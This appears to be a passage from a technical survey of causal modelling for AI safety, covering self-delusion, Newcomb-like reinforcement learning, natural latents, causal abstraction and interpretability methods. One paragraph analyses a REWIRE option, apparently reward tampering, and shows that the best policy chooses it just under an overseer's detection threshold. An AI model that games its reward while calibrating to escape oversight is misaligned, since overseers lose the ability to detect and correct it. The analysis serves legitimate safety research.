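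Song and Cai's remedy is to learn which modules affect which others from the responses that follow actions, and then to use those links to make predictions. A third theorem gives the number of trials needed to find every real link with high probability. For example, 14 trials per link are enough to find all ten links with 95 per cent confidence if each trial has a 0.5 chance of including the relevant action and a 0.8 chance of detecting the response. But the theorem doesn't limit the number of false links. The method also treats any action a module executed as if it were an intervention. This is reasonable if the agent chose the action at random, but a hidden cause of both the action and the response would produce the same pattern, no matter how many trials were run.

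### A model that believes its own actions

A sequence model can make a related mistake even if it has modeled its training data correctly. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model trained on records of the expert correctly learns that the box the expert opens contains the prize.

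Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is, so it picks one at random. If it then treats that choice as if the expert had made it, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in that box, when the correct probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this error a *self-delusion*, because the model takes its own action as evidence about the world.

Let θ be the hidden fact, here the location of the prize, and let o be the observation after action a. Conditioning and intervening give different beliefs about θ:

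P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) represents how the expert's choices depend on what the expert knows. An agent that doesn't know θ has to leave this factor out when it acts. It can still learn from what it observes, so if it opens a box and finds a frog, it knows where the prize is.

The effect can build up over time. In a simulation with five slot machines, the best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The expert chooses the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Each time a model that conditions on its own choices plays a machine, it multiplies the odds that this machine is the best, compared with any other machine, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A loss should divide those odds by 3, so playing a machine and losing doubles them.

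Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the model conditioned on its actions, it settled mostly on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. When it treated its actions as interventions, it explored more, and by the end of each run it was mostly playing the best machine.

Whether conditioning is a mistake depends on the causal structure. Suppose instead of an expert who knows where the prize is, there is a host who waits until someone chooses a box at random and then puts the prize in it. The records are the same as before, but a model that chooses a box is now certain to get the prize. The probability of success after do(a) is 1/2 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the joint distribution of locations, choices and results doesn't determine it. The policy reading does determine it, since the only interventions are on the agent's own actions.

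The same problem can affect a language model, which predicts each word from text that includes its own earlier words. People's words are evidence about what they know or intend. If the model treats its own words as the same kind of evidence, a guess about what a restaurant serves can lead it to repeat the guess. Asking a model for the actions that usually accompany a good result has a similar flaw. In the log with the hidden coin, every success follows action 1, although choosing action 1 doesn't make success more likely.

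The error disappears if no hidden fact influences both the expert's actions and the observations, and it is small if there is such a fact but the observations soon reveal it. Otherwise, Ortega and colleagues propose to train the model on its own actions. After each one, an expert who knows θ reveals what they would have done next, and the training penalizes the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. The expert must be able to respond to situations the model has created. A fixed set of recordings generally isn't enough, because once the model departs from the recorded action, the recording no longer shows what would follow.

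### When the environment predicts the agent

So far, we have assumed that the policy affects the world only through the actions it produces. This assumption can fail if other people or systems know the policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), give the example of self-driving cars. Suppose a car tests careful and aggressive driving by choosing between them at random each day, and other drivers don't know which it has chosen. The results may favour careful driving. But if a company deploys thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers may learn to cut in front of them, and the results would no longer apply.

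The paper takes its name from Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. In Bell and colleagues' version, the transparent box contains 5 and the opaque box contains 10 or nothing. If the agent's policy is to take one box with probability p, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. The expected rewards are then

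- 10p for taking one box;
- 10p + 5 for taking both; and
- p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p for the policy as a whole.

For any given policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the best policy is to always take one box, which earns 10, while always taking both earns 5.

### What reinforcement learning does there

Bell and colleagues study agents that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They call a policy *ratifiable* if every action it takes is the best one, given that the agent has that policy. Their main theorem is that if such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is always to take both boxes, so an agent whose estimates become accurate can't settle on the best policy, which is to take one box. If the agent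 stops exploring, its estimate for the untried action may stay wrong, and the theorem no longer rules out taking one box.

A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment's response varies continuously with the policy, but an agent may never reach it. In *Death in Damascus*, the agent chooses between two cities and earns 10 if it avoids Death, who has predicted its policy. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An agent that keeps exploring but almost always takes whichever action currently looks better can't settle on any policy, because it never mixes evenly. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with three actions in which a wide class of learning agents almost surely never settles, including some whose choice probabilities shift gradually between actions of similar value.

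*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that scores whole policies by their expected reward in the worst case the agent considers possible. The agent finds the best policy in Newcomb's problem, but the implementation handles only problems whose state does not change.

### The correct graph for a predicted agent

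Let B be the contents of the opaque box, A the action and r the reward. The correct graph includes a node for the policy π:

A ← π → B, and A → r ← B.

There is no arrow from A to B, because the predictor has filled the box before the agent acts. An ordinary decision process leaves out the arrow π → B. It assumes that the next state and the reward are independent of the policy, given the current state and action. In this graph, A does not block the path π → B → r, so the assumption fails. One joint distribution still exists for each policy:

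P_π(a, b, r) = π(a) · P(b | π) · P(r | a, b).

The policy reading is therefore still enough to find the best policy, but we can't use the usual shortcut of holding every factor except the agent's own fixed as π varies.

Experiments on actions can't reveal the missing arrow. Suppose an agent always chooses by tossing a fair coin. In one model, a predictor fills the opaque box half the time. In the other, there is no predictor, and the box is full half the time by chance. Each action has the same distribution of outcomes in both models, even if an experimenter forces the action at the last moment. But always taking one box earns 10 in the first model and 5 in the second, while always taking both earns 5 and 10 respectively. An experimenter can tell the models apart only by changing the policy early enough for a predictor to respond.

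Another version of Newcomb's problem fits an ordinary decision process. Bell and colleagues note that no policy node is necessary if the predictor foresees the *action* with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. With an accuracy of 90 per cent, taking one box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 6. An arrow from the action A to the opaque box's contents B can represent this, with the box full 90 per cent of the time after the agent takes one box and 10 per cent after it takes both. The arrow is correct under the policy reading, because the graph gives the right distribution for each policy available to the agent. It is wrong under the interventional reading, because the contents of the box would not change if someone grabbed the agent's arm and made it take the other option.

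The theorem about REWIRE also doesn't apply when a predictor can disable REWIRE, because the theorem assumes that REWIRE works whenever the agent chooses it. Suppose an overseer studies the agent's policy before the agent makes a single choice between honest work, worth 10, and REWIRE, worth 30. If the policy would choose REWIRE with probability above 0.01, the overseer disables it, making it worth 0. The best policy chooses REWIRE with probability exactly 0.01, which earns 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 30 = 10.2 on average. But an agent that learns the value of each action can't settle on this policy or any other, because REWIRE looks better than honest work until the agent chooses it too often, and then it looks worse.

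## Natural latents: an abstraction theorem that uses only probabilities

Two agents can make the same predictions about the world but explain them with different concepts. If an AI system's concepts have no counterpart in human thought, people will struggle to specify what they want from it or to understand what it has learned. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a condition on probabilities under which one agent can be certain that another agent's model also contains a given concept, perhaps in a different form. The first agent can check this condition without knowing anything about the other's concepts.

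### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observable variables, X₁ and X₂. Their models give the same joint distribution of the observables, but each explains it with a different latent variable, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob. Wentworth and Lorell define two properties that a latent variable Λ may have:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
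- **Redundancy.** Either observable alone is enough to work out Λ. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The bias of a coin mediates between two batches of flips. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any patch reveals the colour. A latent with both properties is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. We can find the temperature almost exactly by measuring either of two separate portions of the gas, and once we know it, we learn almost nothing about one portion from the details of the other.

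Both properties can hold approximately, with an error measured in bits. H(A | B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains after learning B. If A is a fair coin flip and B is independent of it, H(A | B) is 1 bit. I(A; B | C) is the average amount by which learning B reduces the uncertainty about A when C is already known. The mediation error is I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), and the redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂). When either error is zero, the corresponding property holds exactly.

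### A mediator determines every redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that if Λ is a mediator and R is redundant, then Λ determines R. Suppose both properties are exact. Given a value λ of the mediator, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both of them equal R. For any value r,

P(R=r | λ) = P(f₁(X₁)=r | λ) · P(f₂(X₂)=r | λ) = P(R=r | λ)².

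Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so R is certain once we know λ.

The approximate version follows from standard identities. Learning X₁ leaves little uncertainty about R, so any uncertainty that remains given Λ is mostly information that X₁ would supply:

H(R | Λ) ≤ H(R | X₁) + I(R; X₁ | Λ).

The last term can be large only if X₁ and X₂ share information that Λ misses, or if X₂ fails to determine R:

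I(R; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R | X₂).

Together these give

H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂),

which is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_med is the mediation error of Λ and ε_red is the redundancy error of R.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, since it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents determine each other.

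### The translatability theorem

Suppose that Alice's latent Λ_A is a mediator and that Bob's latent Λ_B can be any mediator. By the second theorem, Alice can guarantee that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B if and only if Λ_A is natural.

If Λ_A is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it by the first theorem. For the converse, suppose Λ_A is a function of any mediator Bob might use. X₁ is a mediator, because once we know X₁, learning X₂ adds no information about X₁. Λ_A must therefore be a function of X₁. By the same argument it must be a function of X₂, so it is redundant. Since Λ_A was already a mediator, it is natural.

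The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but Alice and Bob still have to find it. They must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Bob's latent may contain much more than Alice's, in which case hers translates into his model but not vice versa.

### An example with a coin

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the first theorem with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails was more common. She then repeats this with another 1,000 flips.

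The bias exactly mediates between the two batches. The median of the first batch is approximately redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median. On average, seeing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which have a prior probability of about 0.06.

With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median given the bias at about 0.12 bits. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy terms is zero and the bound improves to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

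Neither the bias nor the median is an exact natural latent. The bias can't be determined exactly from the flips. The batches are still dependent given the median, because the prediction for the second batch is different if the first had 90 per cent heads than if it had 60 per cent.

### How noise limits natural latents

Exact natural latents are rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) starts with two observables, X₁ and X₂, that both show the same fair bit, which is a natural latent. If a fresh coin toss replaces one of the copies with probability 0.01, the observables still share 0.955 bits of information, but every combination of values is possible. Any function of X₁ that always matches a function of X₂ must then be constant, so no exact natural latent exists.

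The essay compares three measures of what two variables share: the most information that can be determined with certainty from either variable alone, their mutual information, and the least information that an exact mediator must contain. An exact natural latent exists only if all three are equal. For a fair bit and a copy that is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the measures are 0, 0.531 and 0.873 bits, so no exact natural latent exists.

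A sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), derives an equation that relates the errors of any latent:

I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) = I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂).

Each term on the left is a redundancy error, measured here as the information about Λ that one observable adds once the other is known. For the bit and its noisy copy, the redundancy errors of an exact mediator must total at least 0.873 − 0.531 = 0.342 bits.

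More data does not always reduce the error. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the bias of a die is an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls. But however long the batches are, the second doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and adds about half a bit of information about the bias. For two strongly correlated Gaussian variables, allowing some mediation error can reduce the largest error to about a fifth of a bit, but no lower.

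### Graphs that state only factorizations

Wentworth and Lorell write their conditions and proofs as Bayesian networks. They take the joint distribution as given and use each graph to state that the distribution factorizes in a certain way. A graph may include unnecessary arrows, so a distribution in which all the variables are independent satisfies every graph.

Their notation for redundancy, R ← X₁ → R, has the same variable at both ends and would make little sense as a causal claim. Two copies of R can be independent given X₁ only if X₁ leaves no uncertainty about R, so the graph is another way to write H(R | X₁) = 0. In the gas example, its arrows point from the molecules to the temperature, although one would normally use the temperature to explain the molecules.

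Both theorems therefore hold under the factorization reading. Their hypotheses and conclusions involve only entropies of joint distributions, so if two models have the same distributions, each hypothesis or conclusion is true of both or of neither.

### A shared concept with different causal roles

Suppose two screens at a railway station always show the same platform number, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. In one model, the control room sends the number to both screens. In the other, the control room sends it only to the first screen, which the second screen copies. Both models give the same joint distribution, and in both, the displayed number is an exact natural latent over the two screens.

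Now a technician forces the first screen to show platform 2. If the control room supplies both screens, the second screen shows platform 2 with probability 0.5. If the second screen copies the first, it shows platform 2 for certain.

Alice may believe the common-cause model and Bob the copying model. The theorem correctly implies that their concepts of "the platform number" match, but they still disagree about what the technician's override will do. Similarly, a person who has translated an AI system's concept into a familiar one can't conclude that the system expects the same effects as they do from acting on what the concept describes.

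Interventions can also change which latents are natural. If the technician sets the first screen by tossing a coin, the screens no longer share any information in the common-cause model, but the number on display is still a natural latent in the copying model. Predicting whether a natural latent will survive an intervention therefore requires the interventional reading. The theory of causal abstraction, covered in the next section, also requires a high-level concept to respect interventions.

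### Small average errors and rare events

The error bounds are averages over the original distribution, so a large error in a rare event barely affects them. Suppose the control room supplies both screens, but with probability 0.001 a fault makes the second screen show a random number. Alice uses the number on the first screen as her latent, and Bob uses the number on the second. The screens disagree with probability 0.0005, so the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's is about 0.006 bits. If an engineer triggers the fault, the second screen provides no information about the first and the uncertainty rises to 1 bit.

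This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the redundancy error also rises to 1 bit. But the old error no longer implies a useful bound. If an average uncertainty is at most ε, the uncertainty within an event of probability p can be as high as ε/p. For the fault, this limit is about 6 bits, which is uninformative for a variable with only 1 bit. An intervention can also produce events that originally had probability zero, and for those the old error gives no limit.

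Carol's coin has the same problem. On average, knowing its bias leaves only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the median. But if someone replaces the coin with a fair one, the median is almost completely uncertain even though Carol knows the bias exactly.

The theorem also assumes that the agents agree exactly about the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that it can fail badly when they don't. Let X₁ be a million random bits sent down a channel and X₂ the million bits that come out. Alice is almost certain that the channel works, and Bob is almost certain that its output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's hypothesis a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰.

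About 50 bits of evidence would move either Alice or Bob to the other's view, far fewer than the million bits in the message. Yet their latents differ by a million bits, because the message is an approximate natural latent for Alice, while for Bob an empty latent, which contains no information, is natural to within about a billionth of a bit.

Some commenters found this result acceptable, since a short scientific paper can rightly change how a researcher divides up a subject. Another proposed comparing distributions by the policies they recommend, which would mean taking interventions into account. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) gives a related theorem that if a latent remains natural over a mixture of distributions when the weights change, it is natural over each distribution separately. One could apply this theorem to the distributions that different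 interventions would produce, but finding those distributions requires a causal model or experiments.

### Condensation: many latents with different scopes

A natural latent is a single variable, but most data contain several features, each shared by different observables. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) gives every latent a scope, the set of observables it helps to determine. The latents whose scopes include an observable must together be enough to reconstruct it.

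*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner 2026) illustrates the theory with three-word texts. A fair coin selects the topic, animals or tools. Each word is then drawn independently, with equal probability, from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals, or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. Storing the words separately takes 2 bits per word, or 4 bits for any two words. But any two words contain only 3 bits of information, because they share a topic. A better description stores the topic once, in 1 bit, with all three words as its scope, and adds 1 bit for each word.

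Condensation scores a description on every subset of the observables. The score is the total information in all latents whose scope overlaps the subset, and it can't be lower than the subset's entropy. A *perfect condensation* has a score equal to this entropy for every subset, as the description with the shared topic does.

Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, explain the resulting agreement theorem. For any latent in one perfect condensation, the latents in another perfect condensation that have the same scope or a broader one together determine it. Agreement between two natural latents is a special case, because an exact natural latent gives a perfect condensation when its scope is all the observables and each observable is also stored separately.

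Perfect condensation is as fragile as exact naturality, because any single observable in a latent's scope must reveal the latent. Eisenstat has an approximate theorem and, in *Research directions in condensation* (2026), looks for weaker conditions that still imply a useful kind of agreement. In one example, two people summarize a random walk by recording its position at different times. Their records don't match one to one, but a few positions from one record nearly determine each position in the other. Eisenstat says less artificial examples are still needed.

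The agreement theorem, like Wentworth and Lorell's, needs only the factorization reading. Kirchner's texts could come from a writer who chooses a topic in advance, or from one who picks the first word at random from all four words and then keeps to its topic. The distribution and its perfect condensation would be the same in both cases. But replacing the first word with "saw" before the writer continues would affect the later words only if the writer takes the topic from the first word.

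Kirchner found a related difference when training a small language model on these texts. The topic correlates with all three words, so its scope by correlation is all three. Another way to assign a scope is to delete the topic from the model's internal activity and see which predictions get worse. Only the predictions of the second and third words would get worse, because the model has to predict the first before it has any information about the topic. Deletion shows how the model uses the concept, while condensation concerns the structure of the data. Kirchner's experiments compared methods for extracting concepts from models. They did not test the theorem's prediction that two good descriptions agree.

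### Recovering direction from probabilities

Probabilities can sometimes provide evidence about direction if we add an assumption. The graphs X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent, so independences between X and Y can't distinguish them. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) also considers variables that can be computed from X and Y.

A *finite factored set* represents the possible worlds as all combinations of several factors, which serve as independent sources of randomness. The *history* of a variable X, written h(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines X. X comes before Y if h(X) is a subset of h(Y), and strictly before if h(Y) contains additional factors.

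Garrabrant's simplest example has two bits, X and Y. Let V be 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose that X and V have no factors in common and that V is not constant. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Y and V together determine X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(V). None is in h(V), so h(X) is part of h(Y).
2. X and Y together determine V, and h(V) has nothing in common with h(X), so h(V) is also part of h(Y).
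3. V is not constant, so h(V) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X), so X is strictly before Y.

In practice, we observe probabilities rather than factors. Garrabrant's main theorem connects the two. Its simplest form is that two variables have no factors in common if and only if they are independent in every distribution that makes the factors independent. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) restate the theory in *Factored space models* and extend its comparison with causal graphs. They point out that ordinary graphs generally can't represent exactly the right independences when some variables are functions of others, as an average is of the numbers averaged. Factored space models can include both kinds of variable, so they are better suited to describing a system at several levels of detail.

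### The assumption of no coincidences

To infer from a single distribution that X and V have no factors in common, we must assume that their independence is not a coincidence. Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.6, Y copies it with probability 0.9, and V is 1 when X and Y differ. Then V is 1 with probability 0.1 whatever X is. But V depends on Y, since it is 1 with probability about 0.07 when Y is 1 and about 0.14 when Y is 0. Garrabrant's argument therefore puts X before Y.

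A process that starts with Y can produce the same distribution. It makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.58, then makes X equal to 1 with probability 0.931 if Y is 1 and 0.143 if Y is 0, to three decimal places. V is then independent of X only because the three probabilities happen to balance exactly. The inference assumes that such coincidences don't occur, which rules out this process. Garrabrant and colleagues call a model that satisfies this assumption a *perfect map*: its structure implies every independence in the distribution. Without the assumption, a single-factor model fits any distribution and gives no information about order.

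If X is a fair coin, as in the first section's version of this example, V is independent of both X and Y. The argument would then imply that X comes strictly before Y and Y strictly before X, which is impossible, so at least one of the independences must be a coincidence. Garrabrant and colleagues note that such a coincidence is fragile, because if one of two coins lands heads 51 per cent of the time, their xor is no longer independent of the other coin.

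The variables to compare are also less fixed than in a causal graph. Garrabrant suggests that the method could help identify which concepts are basic. In the two-bit example, X and V are basic and Y is derived from them. Similarly, if someone chooses a symbol's colour and shape independently, colour and shape are more basic than a concept such as "blue and round, or green and square". But Garrabrant leaves open whether any algorithm can always decide if a given order follows from a list of independences.

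### Coming before is not the same as causing

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in a factored space model built from a causal graph, one node is strictly before another exactly when it is the other's ancestor. Their construction gives each node its own factors. For variables with no randomness of their own, such as exact copies of other variables, the order can differ from the causal order.

Suppose the control room now chooses platform 2 with probability 0.6. The first screen shows that choice exactly, and the second shows the wrong number with probability 0.1. The history of the first screen contains only the control room's choice, while the history of the second also contains the error, so the first screen is strictly before the second. This order is the same whether the second screen gets its number from the control room or copies it from the first screen, because the same two factors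 determine both screens. But overriding the first screen affects the second only if the second copies it, so the order alone does not determine the effect of an intervention, even with the assumption of no coincidences.

The original, error-free screens and the natural latent they share all have the same history, so neither screen is strictly before the other. In general, an exact natural latent that both observables always determine has a history contained in both of theirs. Like a common cause, it therefore comes no later than either observable, even if one observable causes the other.

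Noise can also hide a real causal order. *From Finite Factors to Bayes Nets* points out that X is not before Y if X contains any randomness that does not affect Y. Suppose the second screen copies the first, and a passenger sometimes misreads the first screen. The passenger's mistakes don't affect the second screen, so the passenger's reading is not before the second screen, although the first screen is.

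## Causal abstraction: when a high-level model must predict interventions

Two agents can share a natural latent and still disagree about what happens when someone changes the thing it describes. *Causal abstraction* is a stricter standard that also requires a high-level model to predict the effects of interventions. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of AI models, use it to test whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm.

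### The commuting condition

Let L be a detailed model of a system and H a simpler one. A function τ summarizes each state of L as a state of H, and a function ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The central condition goes back to work by Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write it as

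τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)), for every intervention i that ω translates.

Here Lᵢ is the low-level model after the intervention, and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. Intervening on the low-level model and then summarizing the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and applying it to the high-level model.

For example, suppose two taps fill a tank for 10 minutes at x₁ and x₂ litres per minute, so the volume is y = 10x₁ + 10x₂. The high-level model has only the total flow X and the volume Y = 10X. If someone sets the taps to 2 and 3, the low-level model gives 50 litres, which we summarize as X = 5 and Y = 50. If we instead translate the intervention into X = 5 and run the high-level model, it also gives Y = 50. The two results agree for every setting of the taps, so the condition holds.

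In 2019, Beckers and Halpern added the requirement that an abstraction be *constructive*, meaning that each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, which alone determines its value. The tank meets this requirement because X depends only on the taps and Y only on the volume. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that the requirement matters because two models can agree under all corresponding interventions even if the high-level variables don't each have a particular place in the low-level model.

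### Agreement on observations, interventions or counterfactuals

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) grades abstractions by the levels of the causal hierarchy. A high-level model may give the correct probabilities for observations only, for observations and interventions, or for counterfactuals as well. The correct probability of a high-level event is the sum of the probabilities of all the low-level events that τ maps to it.

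In their example, a cancer drug comes in two doses a month apart. Half the patients are wealthy. Wealthy patients take both doses with probability 0.64, and the others with probability 0.04. Wealthy patients who take both doses recover with probability 0.9. All other patients recover with probability 0.1.

Suppose researchers leave out wealth and merge the doses into one variable X, which is 1 if the patient takes both. Most patients with X = 1 are wealthy, and their recovery rate is (0.32 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1) / 0.34, or about 0.853. Xia and Bareinboim describe a high-level model in which recovery depends only on X and independent noise, with probability 0.853 if X is 1 and 0.1 if X is 0. This model matches every observed frequency of X and recovery. But if a hospital gave everyone both doses, the recovery rate would be only ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5.

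We can build another high-level model that also gets the interventions right, by replacing wealth with three types of patient:

- 10 per cent always recover, and take both doses with probability 0.34.
- 40 per cent recover only after both doses, and take them with probability 0.64.
- 50 per cent never recover, and take both doses with probability 0.1.

The patient-type model gives the correct recovery rates in the records and in any experiment on X, but it is wrong about how many of the patients who took both doses and did not recover would have recovered if they had missed a dose. In the low-level model, one wealthy patient in ten would recover only by missing a dose, and these patients make up 64 per cent of that group. The patient-type model puts the share at zero, because in that model the drug never harms anyone.

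| Quantity | Low-level model | Simple model | Patient-type model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery among patients who took both doses | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| Recovery if everyone takes both doses | 0.5 | 0.853 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a patient who took both doses and did not recover would have recovered otherwise | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0 |

A hospital could rely on the patient-type model to decide whether to use the drug, but a court could not rely on it to decide whether the drug was to blame for a patient's death.

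D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, develop methods for learning an abstraction from observations alone, such as a map from the activity of small brain regions to that of whole lobes. They warn that the two models are sure to agree on interventions only under the true abstraction, and that the data may not identify it. If the data follow normal distributions centred on zero, a linear map fits exactly as well as its negative, and the wrong one would translate an increase in activity into a decrease.

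### Raising total cholesterol by 10

Some high-level variables are too coarse for any model to predict the effect of setting them. Treat total cholesterol as the sum of a harmful kind, LDL, and a protective kind, HDL. Suppose that a patient's yearly risk of a heart attack, in cases per 10,000, is

20 + LDL − 2 × HDL.

A patient with an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50 has a total of 180 and a risk of 50. There are many ways to raise the total by 10:

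| Intervention | LDL | HDL | Total | Risk per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise LDL by 10 | 140 | 50 | 190 | 60 |
| Raise HDL by 10 | 130 | 60 | 190 | 30 |
| Raise both by 5 | 135 | 55 | 190 | 45 |
| Raise LDL by 30 and lower HDL by 20 | 160 | 30 | 190 | 120 |

All four interventions translate into "set the total to 190", and a high-level model has only one result for that intervention, so no such model can satisfy the commuting condition. More data would not help, because the effect of that intervention is undefined until someone specifies how the total would rise.

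Total cholesterol can still be useful for prediction. In a population where everyone has an HDL of 50, people whose total is 10 higher have a risk that is 10 higher. In a population where everyone has an LDL of 130, people whose total is 10 higher have a risk that is 20 lower. Both statements are correct for their own populations, but neither gives the effect of raising the total.

One remedy is to choose a better summary. In this model, LDL − 2 × HDL satisfies the condition, because the risk depends on nothing else. Another remedy is to restrict the interventions. If the only available intervention is a diet that raises LDL by 8 and HDL by 2, it always raises the risk by 4.

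Xia and Bareinboim similarly summarize food by its calories, counting 4 per gram of carbohydrate or protein and 9 per gram of fat. Five grams of carbohydrate and five grams of protein therefore both count as 20 calories. Calories are a suitable causal variable for predicting body mass only if those two portions have the same effect on it.

This problem also affects the incentive theorems that need the interventional reading, because they assume that setting a variable has a definite effect. Suppose a diagram of a recommender system has a node for "engagement", defined as the total hours a user spends reading and arguing. If an hour of reading and an hour of arguing lead to different numbers of clicks, the value of controlling engagement is not well defined.

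### Interchange interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that researchers can set the variables of a neural network exactly, unlike those of the weather, a brain or an economy. The network's program is a structural causal model with known functions, and its variables are activations, the numbers that its units compute. We can overwrite any activation and run the rest of the network as usual. If the network is deterministic, this also answers counterfactual questions, because there is no hidden noise to hold fixed.

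*Hierarchical equality* is one task used to test this approach. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (B₁) and whether the second does (B₂), then checks whether B₁ = B₂.

A small network adapted from Geiger, Harding and Icard does the task for inputs of 0 and 1. Its first hidden layer computes

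h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

With a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄, the later layers compute

y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)),

where y = 0 means "yes". The first pair matches exactly when h₁ = h₂, so these two units correspond to B₁. Similarly, h₃ and h₄ correspond to B₂.

An *interchange intervention* tests this correspondence by running the network on one input while giving some activations the values they would have on another. On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), a is 0, b is 1 and y is 0.01, so the answer is "no". On the input (1, 0, 0, 0), h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. If we copy these two values into the run on (1, 1, 0, 1), then a and b are both 1, y is 0 and the answer becomes "yes". After the same swap in the algorithm, neither pair counts as matching, so its answer is also "yes". *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the proportion of these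 tests in which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of units. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers looked for separate groups of units for B₁ and B₂ in a network trained on hierarchical equality and found none. They found the two variables after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer, so that each new coordinate combined many units. Their method, *distributed alignment search*, learns a rotation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates the result back into ordinary activations.

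### Probing and patching

Interpretability researchers often call interchange interventions *activation patching*. Asiaee's *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) traces several such methods to the same interventional logic. *Probing*, an older method, trains a classifier to predict a variable from a network's activations without changing the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses the causal hierarchy to classify what such methods can establish.

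To apply the two-model test to probes, suppose units h and k are both 1 when the first pair matches and 0 otherwise. One network computes its answer from h, and another computes it from k. The two networks have the same activations and answers on every input, so a probe on h is perfectly accurate in both. But changing h affects the answer only in the network that uses h. Probabilities are therefore enough to establish that h carries the information, but the claim that the network uses h is about interventions.

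Patching can also mislead, because it may put a network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose unit c is −1 or 1 depending on some variable but has no effect on the output, while unit d affects the output but is 0 on every input. A researcher patches only the component of (c, d) along the direction (1, 1). Copying this component from an input with c = 1 to an input with c = −1 changes (c, d) from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The output may then change just as the researcher predicted, although neither unit contributes to differences in the output when the network runs normally.

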